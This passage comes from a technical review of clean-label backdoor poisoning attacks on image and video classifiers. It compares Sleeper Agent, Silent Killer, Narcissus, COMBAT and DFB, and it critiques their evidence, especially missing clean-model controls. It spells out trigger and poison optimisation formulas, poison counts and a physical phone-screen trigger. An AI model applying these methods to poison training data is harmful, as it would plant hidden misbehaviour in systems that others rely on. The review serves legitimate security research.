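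In Souri and colleagues' main experiments, the surrogate has the same architecture as the victim's network but a different random starting point, and the victim trains from scratch. With 500 poisoned images, the source-specific success rate, averaged over random pairs of classes, was 85% for ResNet-18, 73% for MobileNetV2 (a compact network designed for phones) and 75% for VGG11. Poisoning hardly changed clean accuracy, which for ResNet-18 was 92.3% without it and 92.2% with it.

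With fewer poisons, the attack still succeeded on ResNet-18 25% of the time with 50 altered images, 50% with 100 and 72% with 250. It is more sensitive to the perturbation budget. Cutting the budget from 16/255 to 12/255 lowered the success rate from 85% to 63%, and at 8/255 it was 37%. This sensitivity matters for the claim that the noise is unnoticeable, because Souri and colleagues themselves cite evidence that people can detect poisoned images at 16/255.

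The success rate with ResNet-18 averaged 85% but was above 95% in most trials, so a minority of class pairs must have done much worse. Souri and colleagues suggest that some classes contain objects so large that they dominate the image even with the patch on it. The patch measures 8 by 8 pixels and covers 6.25% of a CIFAR-10 image. Its pattern seems to matter little, since using a different random patch in each trial gave an average success rate of 82%. The later Silent Killer attack nevertheless combines gradient matching with a trigger computed for the purpose.

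The poisons don't have to come from the target class. Souri and colleagues chose the images with the largest gradients from all ten classes and kept their correct labels. The success rate was 42% with 1% of the training set altered and 67% with 3%. This works because gradient matching only needs the images' combined gradient to point in the right direction. An attack that needs the network to associate a stamp with a label could not work this way, because the poisoned images would have many different labels.

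On ImageNet, altering 500 images gave success rates of 44% for ResNet-18 and 41% for MobileNetV2. Souri and colleagues describe this as 0.05% of the training set, but it is nearly 40% of the target class, because each of ImageNet's thousand classes has only about 1,300 images. With 250 altered images the rate was 27%. All these rates are far above the 0.1% that random guessing would give, and the patch covered less than 2% of the image.

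Souri and colleagues also compared Sleeper Agent with the two older attacks, using the same class pairs, 500 poisons and a budget of 16/255. Averaged over three architectures, the success rate was 80% for Sleeper Agent, 4.1% for Hidden Trigger and 3.7% for the label-consistent attack. The Hidden Trigger result agrees with what Schwarzschild and colleagues found, though two of them also worked on Sleeper Agent. The comparison puts the label-consistent attack at a disadvantage, because Souri and colleagues had to make its stamp much fainter in the training images to keep within the budget. Turner and colleagues placed no such limit on their visible stamp.

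### When the surrogate and the victim differ

A real attacker may not know which architecture the victim will use. Souri and colleagues simulated this by computing the poisons on some architectures and testing them on others, again with 500 altered CIFAR-10 images. They also tried optimising the noise against an ensemble of several surrogates at once, so that it would not depend on features specific to one network.

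| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network of the victim's architecture, retrained | 85% | 73% | 75% |
| One ResNet-18, retrained | – | 29% | 32% |
| Two MobileNetV2 and two ResNet-34 networks | 70% | – | 46% |
| Four networks of the other two architectures | 63% | 42% | 55% |
| Six networks, including the victim's architecture | 68% | 67% | 85% |

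When the surrogate is a single ResNet-18, the attack's success rate falls by more than half if the victim model has a different architecture. The drop depends on the direction of transfer. Poisons computed on a VGG11 worked on a ResNet-18 57% of the time, although VGG11 is the weaker network.

Ensembles recover much of the loss. Four surrogates of other architectures raised the success rate on MobileNetV2 from 29% to 42% and on VGG11 from 32% to 55%, even without retraining. The ensemble that reached 70% on ResNet-18 included ResNet-34, a deeper version of the same design, so the 63% in the row below is a fairer measure of transfer between architectures. On average, leaving the victim's architecture out of the ensemble lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points, mostly because of large drops on MobileNetV2 and VGG11.

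Geiping and colleagues found the same pattern in targeted poisoning. Poisons crafted on a single ResNet-18 succeeded against VGG11 in only 8% of trials, and using four ResNet-18 surrogates did not help. An ensemble of six networks, two from each of three architectures including VGG11, raised the rate to 35%. Variety among the surrogates therefore seems to matter more than their number. If the attacker knows the victim's architecture, an ensemble adds little to retraining. Souri and colleagues achieved 88% success with four retrained ResNet-18 surrogates, compared with 85% with one.

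In these tests, the attacker does not know the victim's architecture but trains the surrogates on the same CIFAR-10 training set that the victim later uses with the poisons added. An attacker with only similar data would probably do worse, but the experiments do not measure by how much. Geiping and colleagues also tested one commercial system, Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model on uploaded data without revealing its architecture. They altered 0.1% of ImageNet with a large perturbation budget of 32/255. In all five runs, the attacker's class was among the model's five most likely answers for the chosen image, but it was the top answer in only one.

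### One source class, and data from every class

An attacker using either method has to decide in advance which class to redirect. Zeng and colleagues point out that Sleeper Agent's two-level problem could in principle cover every class, but the algorithm aligns the poisons with patched images of a single source class. Souri and colleagues report success rates for that class only, so their 85% doesn't measure how often the patch would make the model classify images from other classes as birds.

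The need for a surrogate trained on all the classes is a more serious restriction. Hidden Trigger needs a network whose features distinguish the source and target classes, and Zeng and colleagues note that it works best when that network was trained on clean images of every class. Sleeper Agent needs gradients from a network that performs the victim's whole task. This may be easy for a standard dataset, because the attacker can download a trained network. Geiping and colleagues used a downloaded network to compute their ImageNet poisons in under four hours on a graphics processor.

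Sleeper Agent's retraining step requires the full training set, so an attacker cannot carry it out with only a downloaded network. Without retraining, the ImageNet success rate was half as high. In the face-recognition case that Zeng and colleagues describe, an attacker has neither the other users' photographs nor a ready-made classifier for that group.

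## Universal adversarial perturbations as triggers: the video attack and Silent Killer

Sleeper Agent optimises the poisoned images but uses an arbitrary patch as its trigger. An attacker with a surrogate model can also optimise the trigger, by searching for a pattern that already pushes the surrogate towards the target class. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2020) did this for video classifiers, and *Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) did it for image classifiers. Their success rates are high but hard to interpret, because such a trigger can also fool an unpoisoned model.

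### One pattern for most images

Turner and colleagues computed a separate adversarial perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single small pattern v can work on most images. If f(x) is the class that a model gives to image x, the pattern is universal when

Pr[ f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ, with ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε

for some small δ. Their algorithm went through a set of images and added together the small changes that pushed each one to the edge of its class. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives a sense of the effect. Patterns with a norm of at most 4% of the image's own norm changed the predictions of leading classifiers on about 80% of images or more.

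A linear classifier shows how one pattern can affect so many images. The difference between its scores for two classes on an image x is w · x + b, where the weights w and the constant b are fixed, so adding a pattern v changes the difference by w · v for every image. Deep networks are not linear, but the existence of universal perturbations means that their weaknesses overlap a good deal across images.

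For Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, any wrong answer counted as a success. A backdoor attacker wants one particular class t, and so needs a targeted universal perturbation:

v = argmin over v of the average of L(F(x + v), t) over images x from other classes, subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

F is a trained network with fixed parameters. The attacker searches for v as for an ordinary adversarial example, except that each step lowers the average loss over a batch of images.

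### Why image attacks did poorly on video

Zhao and colleagues first ran Turner and colleagues' attack on harder data. In every test, they altered 30% of the target class and used a trigger that covered 1% of the image.

| Data | What makes it harder than CIFAR-10 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Many classes with few images each | 43.7% |
| Ten classes of VOC2012 photographs | High resolution (224 by 224 pixels) | 25.2% |
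| Ten classes of UCF-101 video clips | Video | 47.2% |
| All of UCF-101 | All of the above | 1.1% |

They concluded that each of these conditions weakens a clean-label attack, and that the combination defeats it. The size of the input illustrates the difficulty. One of their video models takes 64 frames at a time, or about 9.6 million values, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of each condition, because the number of poisons also changes. Thirty per cent of a class is 1,500 images in CIFAR-10, 150 in CIFAR-100 and only about 30 clips in UCF-101. The image and video tests also used different networks. Still, the attack clearly failed on the full video dataset, where its success rate was 1.1%.

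### Computing the video trigger

The attacker in Zhao and colleagues' attack knows the victim's architecture and has the training data. The attacker trains a clean model and uses it to compute a square patch for the bottom right corner of the video, with a pattern that can differ from frame to frame. If m is a mask that equals 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, a clip x with the patch p becomes

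x̃ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The attacker then looks for the p that minimises the average of L(F(x̃), t) over clips from all the other classes. Zhao and colleagues took 2,000 steps, each based on ten randomly chosen clips. The patch replaces the pixels underneath it, so it needs no limit on how much each value changes. It is small rather than faint, and at 20 by 20 pixels it covers 0.8% of a frame.

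A patch like this gives the network false evidence for the target class. This helps the attack at test time, when the patch appears on clips of other classes, but may hinder it during training. On target-class clips, the patch supports the correct label and makes the clips easier to classify, whereas the label-consistent attack aims to make them harder.

Zhao and colleagues therefore also made the target-class clips harder to classify. Before adding the patch, they applied an adversarial perturbation of up to 16 grey levels per value, computed separately for each clip on the clean model. They tried two versions. The "uniform" version pushes the model towards giving every class the same probability, so the clip loses its strong features. The "targeted" version maximises the loss for the correct class, as Turner and colleagues did, and tends to give the clip strong features of some other class.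 Despite the name, its formula does not specify a wrong class. The victim trains on perturbed clips with the patch, while at test time the attacker adds only the patch to an ordinary clip.

### Results on video

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on two datasets of human action videos, UCF-101 and the smaller HMDB-51. The victim models were I3D and CNN+LSTM. I3D processes space and time together, and they fine-tuned a version pretrained on a large video dataset on the poisoned data. CNN+LSTM extracts features from each frame with a fixed image network and passes them to a second network that handles sequences. Without poisoning, I3D had an accuracy of 91.5% on UCF-101 and 63.4% on HMDB-51, and CNN+LSTM had 76.6% and 45.3%. Poisoning caused no obvious drop in accuracy.

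They altered 30% of the clips in the target class, or 0.3% of all clips in UCF-101 and 0.6% in HMDB-51. With a 20-by-20 patch, their attack against I3D on UCF-101 had an average success rate of 82% when each of ten classes was the target in turn, with a range of 70% to 91%. Turner and colleagues' attack never exceeded 3.8% on the same classes. For the class they used in most of their tests, the success rate rose from 61.2% with a 16-by-16 patch to 93.7% with a 28-by-28 patch.

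They also tested each part of the attack separately on I3D, combining three kinds of trigger with the two perturbations.

| Trigger | Data | No perturbation | "Targeted" perturbation | Uniform perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | UCF-101 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed pattern | HMDB-51 | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Random pattern in each frame | UCF-101 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Random pattern in each frame | HMDB-51 | 0.0% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
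| Universal adversarial patch | UCF-101 | 61.1% | 82.2% | 76.9% |
| Universal adversarial patch | HMDB-51 | 69.2% | 81.0% | 81.7% |

The universal patch accounts for most of the attack's success. Perturbing the clips adds 12 to 21 percentage points, but achieves almost nothing with an ordinary trigger. The two ways of perturbing the clips work about equally well, which is a little surprising because Turner and colleagues had argued that a clip with strong features of a wrong class should make a better poison than one with few features of any class.

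The method also helps with still images. On VOC2012, which has 20 classes with about 400 photographs each, it beat Turner and colleagues' attack on a ResNet-50 when both used the same perturbation.

### Silent Killer: optimising the trigger and the poisons

Lederer and colleagues combined a universal trigger with Sleeper Agent's gradient matching. Like Sleeper Agent, the attack is source-specific. The attacker first computes a trigger that pushes the surrogate's predictions from the source class to the target class, then computes the poisons for that trigger. The trigger never appears in the training data.

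In the main version, the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, with the same limit of 16/255 as the poison perturbations. The trigger and the poisons are therefore both hard to see, whereas Sleeper Agent's patch is conspicuous at test time. Another version uses an 8-by-8 patch, as Sleeper Agent does, but optimises its colours without limit. Neither version retrains the surrogate or uses an ensemble.

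Lederer and colleagues used the patch version to measure the effect of optimising the trigger. They altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, trained the victims from scratch, and averaged over 24 pairs of source and target classes. With an arbitrary patch, the success rate was 57% on ResNet-18, 25% on VGG11 and 15% on MobileNetV2. With an optimised patch, it was 96%, 97% and 42%, an average gain of 46 percentage points. With the faint whole-image trigger, it was 90%, 98% and 98%. Poisoning with the optimised patch lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point, though the victims' clean accuracy was already fairly low, at 82% to 86%.

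The attack also transfers well between architectures. Poisons and a trigger computed on one ResNet-18 gave success rates of 82% on VGG11 and 91% on MobileNetV2, compared with about 30% on each for Sleeper Agent with a single retrained ResNet-18. The choice of surrogate still matters, since a MobileNetV2 surrogate gave only 32% on ResNet-18. Lederer and colleagues call this setting black-box, but only the victim's architecture and weights are unknown to the attacker. They gave the attacker the victim's dataset to match Sleeper Agent's setup, and say that data from the same distribution also worked in preliminary tests. In both cases the attacker needs images of at least one class besides the target, which *NARCISSUS* does not require.

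A small test on larger photographs used a ResNet-18 trained on the first ten classes of ImageNet, with 185 images of one class altered. The attack succeeded 76% of the time on the single pair of classes tested.

### The clean-model control

An ordinary backdoor trigger means nothing to a model until poisoning gives it a meaning. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, make this a formal requirement, which is that an unpoisoned model should rarely give the attacker's class when the trigger is present. Testing it takes one extra experiment. Train a model f₀ on the same data without the poisons, add the same trigger to the same test images, and measure

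baseline rate = Pr[ f₀(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

Only success above this baseline is evidence that the model learned something from the poisoning. The baseline test has to use the same trigger strength as the main experiment and, for a source-specific attack, the same pairs of classes. The clean model should also be different from the surrogate. The attacker fitted the trigger to the surrogate, so testing it there would exaggerate its effect on other models.

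Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, ran the control for their attack, which computes a new adversarial trigger for every image. They trained two clean networks from different starting points, used one to compute the triggers and tested them on the other. They did the same with a *BadNets* patch for comparison. This experiment was dirty-label, with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, but the baseline does not depend on how the attacker labels the poisons. Lederer and colleagues report the control for Silent Killer's whole-image trigger.

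| Trigger | Victim | Unpoisoned model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch (Huang and colleagues) | PreResNet-18 | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial, different for each image (Huang and colleagues) | PreResNet-18 | 74.8% | 99.9% |
| Silent Killer, whole image | ResNet-18 | 46.1% | 89.9% |
| Silent Killer, whole image | VGG11 | 74.5% | 97.9% |
| Silent Killer, whole image | MobileNetV2 | 55.8% | 97.9% |

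The *BadNets* patch and Huang and colleagues' adversarial trigger have the same success rate after poisoning. Nearly all of the patch's success comes from the backdoor, but the adversarial trigger already worked on three quarters of images before poisoning. Silent Killer's trigger also achieves between half and three quarters of its post-poisoning success rate without any poisoning.

Poisoning still raises Silent Killer's attack success rate, by 44 percentage points on ResNet-18, 23 on VGG11 and 42 on MobileNetV2. The gain on VGG11 is smaller only because there was less room for improvement. If the trigger still works on every image that it fooled before, poisoning makes it work on 81% of the remaining images on ResNet-18, 92% on VGG11 and 95% on MobileNetV2. The victim model therefore learns to respond more strongly to a trigger that already worked on many images without poisoning.

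The baseline also affects how to interpret Silent Killer's other results. Lederer and colleagues say the attack works with as few as 50 poisoned images, but a 60% success rate on MobileNetV2, for instance, would be barely higher than the trigger achieves without poisoning. They ran the control only where the surrogate and the victim had the same architecture. Universal perturbations often transfer between architectures, so some of the 91% success rate from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 may come from the trigger fooling the victim without a backdoor. They also give no baseline for the optimised patch or the ImageNet test. Optimising the patch raised the success rate by 46 points, which could be because the trigger became easier to learn, better at fooling clean models, or both. They found that gradient matching worked best where the trigger was already good at fooling the surrogate, which fits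 either explanation.

Zhao and colleagues report no clean-model control for the video attack, although their method minimises a clean model's loss on the same outputs that the control would measure. Their ablation, in which random patterns fail and the universal patch succeeds, cannot replace the control, because the patch differs from random patterns in its effect on clean models and possibly also in how easily a network learns it. The theorem by Yu and colleagues does not help either, because it assumes that the trigger makes a clean network less likely to recognise target-class images, and a patch designed to raise the target score should do the opposite.

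Some of Zhao and colleagues' other results suggest that direct fooling accounts for much of the attack's success. When they altered every clip in the target class, the success rate fell to almost zero, whereas Turner and colleagues had found that a network relies completely on an ordinary stamp in that situation. Zhao and colleagues suspect that, with few clean clips left, the network no longer learns the natural features that their patch imitates and relies on something more conspicuous instead. If so, the patch works mainly by imitating natural features, as it would on a clean model.

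Zhao and colleagues also tested a network that uses optical flow, a record of the motion between frames. The patch leaves a trace in the flow during both training and testing, so the network could have learned it as a backdoor. Even with 70% of the target class altered, the attack succeeded 15.2% of the time using the flow alone and 68.5% using the ordinary frames. They attribute the gap to having optimised the patch for the frames rather than the flow.

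The poisons do seem to matter, because the success rate fell sharply when they altered less than 20% of the class. But they also report a 68.1% success rate with what they give as 0.001% of the dataset. That would be a tenth of one clip, so they probably meant 0.1%, or about ten clips. Such a high success rate with so few poisons does not fit well with the sharp fall. The video attack's 82% is best treated as the combined effect of a backdoor and an adversarial patch, in unknown proportions.

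The cause of a model's wrong answer determines what a defence can achieve. Removing every poisoned image from the training set lowers the success rate only to the baseline, which is close to zero for the *BadNets* patch and about 74% for Silent Killer on VGG11. To lower the Silent Killer rate further, the model's owner would need a defence against adversarial examples.

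## A trigger computed from target-class images alone: Narcissus

Unlike Silent Killer, Zeng and colleagues' Narcissus attack needs no images from the victim's other classes. They argue that earlier clean-label attacks needed many poisons because their triggers were arbitrary. A black-and-white square has nothing to do with birds, so a network needs many examples to learn the connection. Narcissus instead looks for a pattern that makes birds even easier to recognise as birds. Their claim about earlier attacks is slightly too broad, since Zhao and colleagues had already computed their video trigger from a trained model, although they needed clips from all the other classes.

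### Lowering the loss instead of raising it

Suppose that the attacker could use F, a clean model trained on the victim's data. The trigger would be the single pattern δ that makes F most confident about the target class t:

δ* = argmin over δ of Σ L(F(x + δ), t) over target-class images x, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Zeng and colleagues start from a blank pattern and take 1,000 gradient steps, each based on a batch of bird images. After each step, they clip every value to between −ε and +ε. The finished pattern covers the whole image. The attacker adds it to a few randomly chosen bird images in the training set and, at test time, adds a stronger copy to images from other classes.

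Turner and colleagues raised the loss on each bird separately before adding a stamp. Narcissus instead lowers the loss with one pattern shared by all images, and uses that pattern as the trigger. Its formula is almost identical to the one for the targeted universal perturbations in the previous section, except that those attacks lower the loss for t on images from other classes, while Narcissus uses only images that already belong to t.

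Like Zhao and colleagues' patch, the pattern should make target-class images easier to classify, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation for why plain stamps fail. If the pattern raises the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.99, the image's influence on training falls from 0.05 to 0.01, so training does less to make the network learn the pattern. Zeng and colleagues call the pattern the most robust and representative feature of the class, and expect it to activate the class more effectively than an arbitrary pattern would. They do not explain how the network learns to use it from a few easy images. The network may learn it early, when its parameters are still close to random and every image is hard to classify.

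### A surrogate trained on outside data

The attacker does not have F, so they need a surrogate. Zeng and colleagues first train a network on public images of the same general kind as the victim's, which teaches it general visual features. For face recognition, these images could be photographs of strangers from the internet. The attacker needs to know that the victim is building a face recogniser, but not whose faces it will recognise. Zeng and colleagues then fine-tune the network for five passes through the target-class images so that it learns what distinguishes that class.

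Training on both sets of images at once gave similar results. Training in two stages takes less computation for an attacker who wants to try several target classes, because the long first stage runs only once.

The attack therefore needs more than target-class images. The abstract of the 2022 version mentions only "representative examples from the target class", but in the version published in 2023, Zeng and colleagues say the attack requires both target-class samples and public data from outside the victim's dataset.

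For a victim trained on CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues used Tiny-ImageNet as the outside data, which has 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. For PubFig, a set of photographs of 83 celebrities, they used CelebA, a larger collection of faces. For a victim trained on Tiny-ImageNet, they used Caltech-256, another collection of object photographs. They say the outside data never shared a class with the victim's. Unless they left some classes out, this is true only of the exact labels, since Tiny-ImageNet has a bullfrog class and CIFAR-10 has a frog class. The surrogate for CIFAR-10 may therefore have learned something about the victim's other classes.

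### Why the pattern might transfer

Zeng and colleagues expect the trigger to work on models quite different from the surrogate because it points towards the inside of the target class. They argue that this direction depends mainly on where the target-class images lie. An ordinary adversarial perturbation instead pushes an image across the boundary into another class, so it depends on what the other classes are and where the model's boundary lies.

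A linear classifier gives a rough idea of how this could work. If it gives class k the score wₖ · x and the probability pₖ, the change to x that lowers the loss fastest is in the direction

Σ pₖ(w_t − wₖ) over all classes k other than t

An adversarial perturbation starts in exactly the opposite direction. As it moves the image, one rival class usually gains most of the probability, and the direction then depends largely on that class. Moving further into the target class reduces the probability of all the rivals, so the direction tends to remain a mixture of their contributions. If the surrogate has hundreds of varied classes, this mixture may resemble that of the victim's other classes, even if no individual class matches.

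However, the other classes still appear in the formula, and deep networks are not linear. Zeng and colleagues support their intuition about the inward direction with experiments and leave a theoretical explanation of the attack's strength to future work.

### Results with very few poisons

In the main experiments, both the surrogate and the victim were ResNet-18 networks, and the victim was trained with random crops and flips or rotations. The trigger's strength was 16/255 in the training images and 48/255 at test time. Each result is an average of three runs.

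| Victim's dataset | Target class | Poisoned images | Share of training set | Narcissus | Best earlier clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bird | 25 | 0.05% | 97.36% | 6.00% |
| PubFig | One celebrity | 3 | 0.024% | 99.89% | 1.55% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Bullfrog | 50 | 0.05% | 85.81% | 4.00% |

The attack had little effect on clean accuracy, which fell from 95.59% to 95.20% on CIFAR-10 and by similar or smaller amounts on the other datasets. Accuracy on the target class also hardly changed. The 25 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 are 0.5% of the bird class, but the 50 in Tiny-ImageNet are 10% of the bullfrog class, because each class there has only 500 training images.

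The most striking result is that the attack succeeded with only three celebrity photographs. Zeng and colleagues attribute this partly to the similarity of faces, which may make it easier to find a pattern that indicates one person and conflicts little with the features of the others. The images are also larger, at 224 by 224 pixels, which gives the attacker many more values to adjust.

The earlier attacks in the comparison had access to all the training data but were limited to far fewer poisons than their designers normally used. Sleeper Agent, which Zeng and colleagues measured on a single source class, had the highest success rates of these attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

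Tripling the trigger's strength at test time makes a large difference to the success rate. *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports a success rate of only 48% for Narcissus with 25 CIFAR-10 poisons and no amplification, though with a different target class. Zeng and colleagues defend the amplification by arguing that even the stronger trigger has a smaller norm than earlier ones, which is true of the l∞ norm but not always of the l2 norm. A whole-image pattern that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 48 has an l2 norm of about 2,660, whereas that of a 3-by-3 patch cannot exceed about 1,325.

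A more serious problem is the lack of a clear clean-model control. Zeng and colleagues write that adding the pattern to any image should maximise its chance of being classified as the target class. If so, the pattern might do this without any poisoning, as Silent Killer's trigger often does. They list a success rate of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 model, but don't state whether its test images carried the Narcissus trigger at triple strength. The images probably carried no trigger, because a ten-class model that is wrong 4.41% of the time would mistake about 0.5% of other images for birds even without one, if its errors were evenly spread. Some of the reported 97.36% success rate may therefore come from the trigger fooling the model without the help of poisoning, and there is no way to tell how much.

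### Changing the surrogate and the trigger's strength

Zeng and colleagues tested every combination of three surrogate and three victim architectures on CIFAR-10, again with 25 poisons.

| Victim | ResNet-18 surrogate | GoogLeNet surrogate | EfficientNet-B0 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.36% | 99.50% | 82.05% |
| GoogLeNet | 99.55% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.97% | 100.00% | 87.82% |

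Matching the surrogate's architecture to the victim's did not help. The ResNet-18 surrogate did worst against another ResNet-18, while GoogLeNet did at least as well as the other surrogates against every victim. GoogLeNet also had the highest accuracy of the three when trained normally, so Zeng and colleagues conclude that the surrogate's quality matters more than its similarity to the victim. This fits their explanation, since a better classifier should better capture what characterises the class, but three architectures are too few to establish the pattern. One would also expect high transfer if the trigger were partly a universal adversarial perturbation.

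They then varied how long they fine-tuned the surrogate and how many steps they took to compute the trigger.

| Steps to compute the trigger | No fine-tuning | 1 pass | 5 passes | 10 passes | 15 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 70.63% | 90.60% | 77.17% | 79.37% | 90.51% |
| 300 | 75.32% | 91.52% | 90.13% | 87.83% | 88.48% |
| 500 | 81.63% | 95.36% | 96.04% | 87.67% | 89.10% |
| 1,000 | 85.88% | 90.61% | 97.36% | 85.74% | 83.80% |

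Even without fine-tuning, when the surrogate had learned only from outside data, the attack succeeded at least 70% of the time, although computing the trigger still required the bird images. It is surprising that such a surrogate could identify the most representative feature of birds, which is some reason to doubt that a close match to the class is essential.

A little fine-tuning usually helps, but too much can hurt. Zeng and colleagues explain that fine-tuning and trigger computation both lower the loss on the same images. If the surrogate is already almost certain that the images show birds, there is little loss left for the trigger to reduce. The results are too uneven to support a precise rule. With 150 steps, one pass and fifteen passes worked equally well, but five did much worse.

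The default setting of five passes and 1,000 steps, which produced the 97.36% in the main comparison, is the best of the twenty combinations. A real attacker could not choose it by checking the victim's success rate. The other combinations reach about 71% to 96%, still far higher than earlier attacks achieved with so few poisons. Zeng and colleagues kept five passes for PubFig and Tiny-ImageNet, so those results do not depend on a separate search for the best fine-tuning length.

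The success rate generally rose with the perturbation budget, while clean accuracy stayed about the same. Even with a budget of 2/255, a change few people would notice in a training image, and 25 poisons, the attack succeeded about 31% of the time, with a spread of 8 percentage points.

### A trigger on a phone screen

An attacker who can only place an object in front of a camera cannot use a pattern that covers every pixel, so Zeng and colleagues computed an 8-by-8-pixel patch for the 64-by-64 images of Tiny-ImageNet. During the optimisation they randomly moved and rotated the patch and shifted its hue, then averaged the gradients over these variations. This method, called expectation over transformation, tends to produce a pattern that still works when a camera captures it from another angle or changes its colours.

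The researchers put the patch on 50 bullfrog images and trained a ResNet-18 on the poisoned data. For comparison, they trained two more networks, one with a white square in place of the patch and one with a random pattern. They then displayed each trigger on an iPhone screen and filmed objects with the phone in view. Only the Narcissus patch made the model output "bullfrog". They did not amplify the patch, because an attacker cannot control the exact pixel values a camera records.

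The demonstration shows that the trigger can still work when photographed from a screen. The evidence is a video of a few scenes, without a success rate over more objects or viewing conditions. The demonstration also doesn't test the same patch on an unpoisoned model. Researchers had already used expectation over transformation to make physical objects that fool clean models, so the patch might have had some effect without the 50 poisons.

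### COMBAT: training the trigger and the surrogate together

Narcissus computes its trigger on a surrogate trained only on clean data, but the victim's network is trained on data that includes the poisons. Ideally, an attacker would design the trigger for the poisoned network, but that network can't be trained until the trigger exists. Sleeper Agent handles a similar problem by periodically retraining its surrogate. COMBAT (Huynh et al.) alternates between updating the trigger and updating the surrogate throughout the computation.

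Their trigger comes from a second network, a generator that produces a different faint pattern for each image. For every batch, the attacker first adds triggers to some of the target-class images and trains the surrogate f on the batch, as the victim would. The attacker then adjusts the generator. If G(x) is an image with its trigger, y its true label and h a separate, clean classifier, the generator learns to minimise

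L(f(G(x)), t) + 0.02 · ‖trigger‖₂ + 0.8 · L(h(G(x)), y)

over images from all classes. The first term makes the poisoned surrogate give the target class, and the second keeps the trigger small. The last requires the clean classifier to go on recognising the image correctly despite the trigger. Huynh and colleagues added it because the generator otherwise tended to produce adversarial noise that worked without poisoning. They also remove fine detail from the trigger and slightly blur the image, to make the poisons harder for a detector to find.

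Unlike Zeng and colleagues, they ran the clean-model control, using a PreActResNet-18 surrogate on CIFAR-10.

| Victim | Without last term: clean model | Without last term: poisoned model | With last term: clean model | With last term: poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 91.3% | 94.7% | 6.6% | 97.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.5% | 93.9% | 13.7% | 98.7% |
| VGG13 | 79.8% | 93.2% | 4.6% | 97.1% |

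Without COMBAT's last term, poisoning made little difference on two of the three architectures. With it, nearly all of the attack's success came from the backdoor, even though the test used different clean models from the one used to train the generator. A network can therefore learn something new from a computed trigger. The trigger also doesn't need to resemble the target class to a clean model. Narcissus aims for that resemblance, while COMBAT's last term discourages it.

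These results use a trigger strength of 10/255 in both training and testing. Huynh and colleagues also used far more poisons than Narcissus, altering 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set (2,500 images, or half of the target class). With only 25 poisons and a strength of 16/255, their attack had a success rate of 72%, compared with 48% for the unamplified Narcissus trigger. Training the surrogate in alternation with the generator also worked better than using a fixed, clean surrogate, especially when the trigger was faint.

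On other datasets, again with 5% of the training set altered, the attack succeeded 84% of the time on ten ImageNet classes and 99.8% of the time on CelebA photographs sorted into eight groups by facial attributes. Triggers transferred well to most other architectures. The exception was a vision transformer, which the attack fooled only 23% of the time on the ImageNet classes. Huynh and colleagues attribute this to the small training set of 13,000 images, since the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against the same kind of model on the much larger CelebA.

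They also trained one generator to produce a different trigger for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the attacker could choose which wrong class the model predicted at test time. This version poisoned images from every class and succeeded 99% of the time, with clean accuracy a little lower at 92.5%.

COMBAT has a smaller trigger than Narcissus and much clearer evidence of a real backdoor, but unlike Narcissus it is impractical for an attacker with little data. Its surrogate, generator and clean classifier are all trained on the full training set, and Huynh and colleagues assume the attacker supplies that whole dataset to the victim. A single user contributing photographs could not carry out the attack in this form.

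### DFB: replacing the victim's images with outside ones

Ma and colleagues object that Narcissus still uses target-class images from the victim's training set. In their DFB attack, the attacker needs to know only the name of one class, such as "frog", and collects pictures of it elsewhere.

The attacker trains a classifier on outside data to distinguish the target class from everything else, then trains a generator to produce a faint pattern for each target-class image. The pattern is meant to stop the classifier from recognising the image as the target class, whereas Narcissus designs its pattern to strengthen that recognition. The attacker can use a different pattern for each image or apply the one that changed the classifier's output most to all of them.

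The single fixed pattern had a success rate of 98.8% on CIFAR-10 with 50 poisoned images, 77.8% on Tiny-ImageNet with 25, and 73.4% on a set of traffic signs with 20. Clean accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point in each case. The version with a separate pattern for each image did slightly worse. The trigger's strength was 16/255 in the training images, but Ma and colleagues state only that they amplified it to "a certain scale" at test time, so the rates are hard to compare with those of other attacks.

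When they added the pattern to frog images, an ordinary clean classifier's average loss rose from 0.0009 to 0.84, equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct label from almost 100% to about 43%. For cats, the loss rose to 2.2, or a probability of about 11%. A *BadNets* patch left the loss below 0.07 for both classes. The DFB pattern thus makes images harder to classify, as Turner and colleagues' attack does, while also serving as the trigger, and the older explanation fits it well.

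A trigger that hides frog features should not by itself make a clean model classify a ship as a frog. Direct fooling is so a less likely explanation for DFB's success than for Narcissus's, though Ma and colleagues do not report the control that would settle this. If their results hold up, a trigger can work with very few poisons while pointing away from the target class, so it does not have to point inward. Later tests, covered in the comparison of attacks, challenge the class-alignment explanation more directly.

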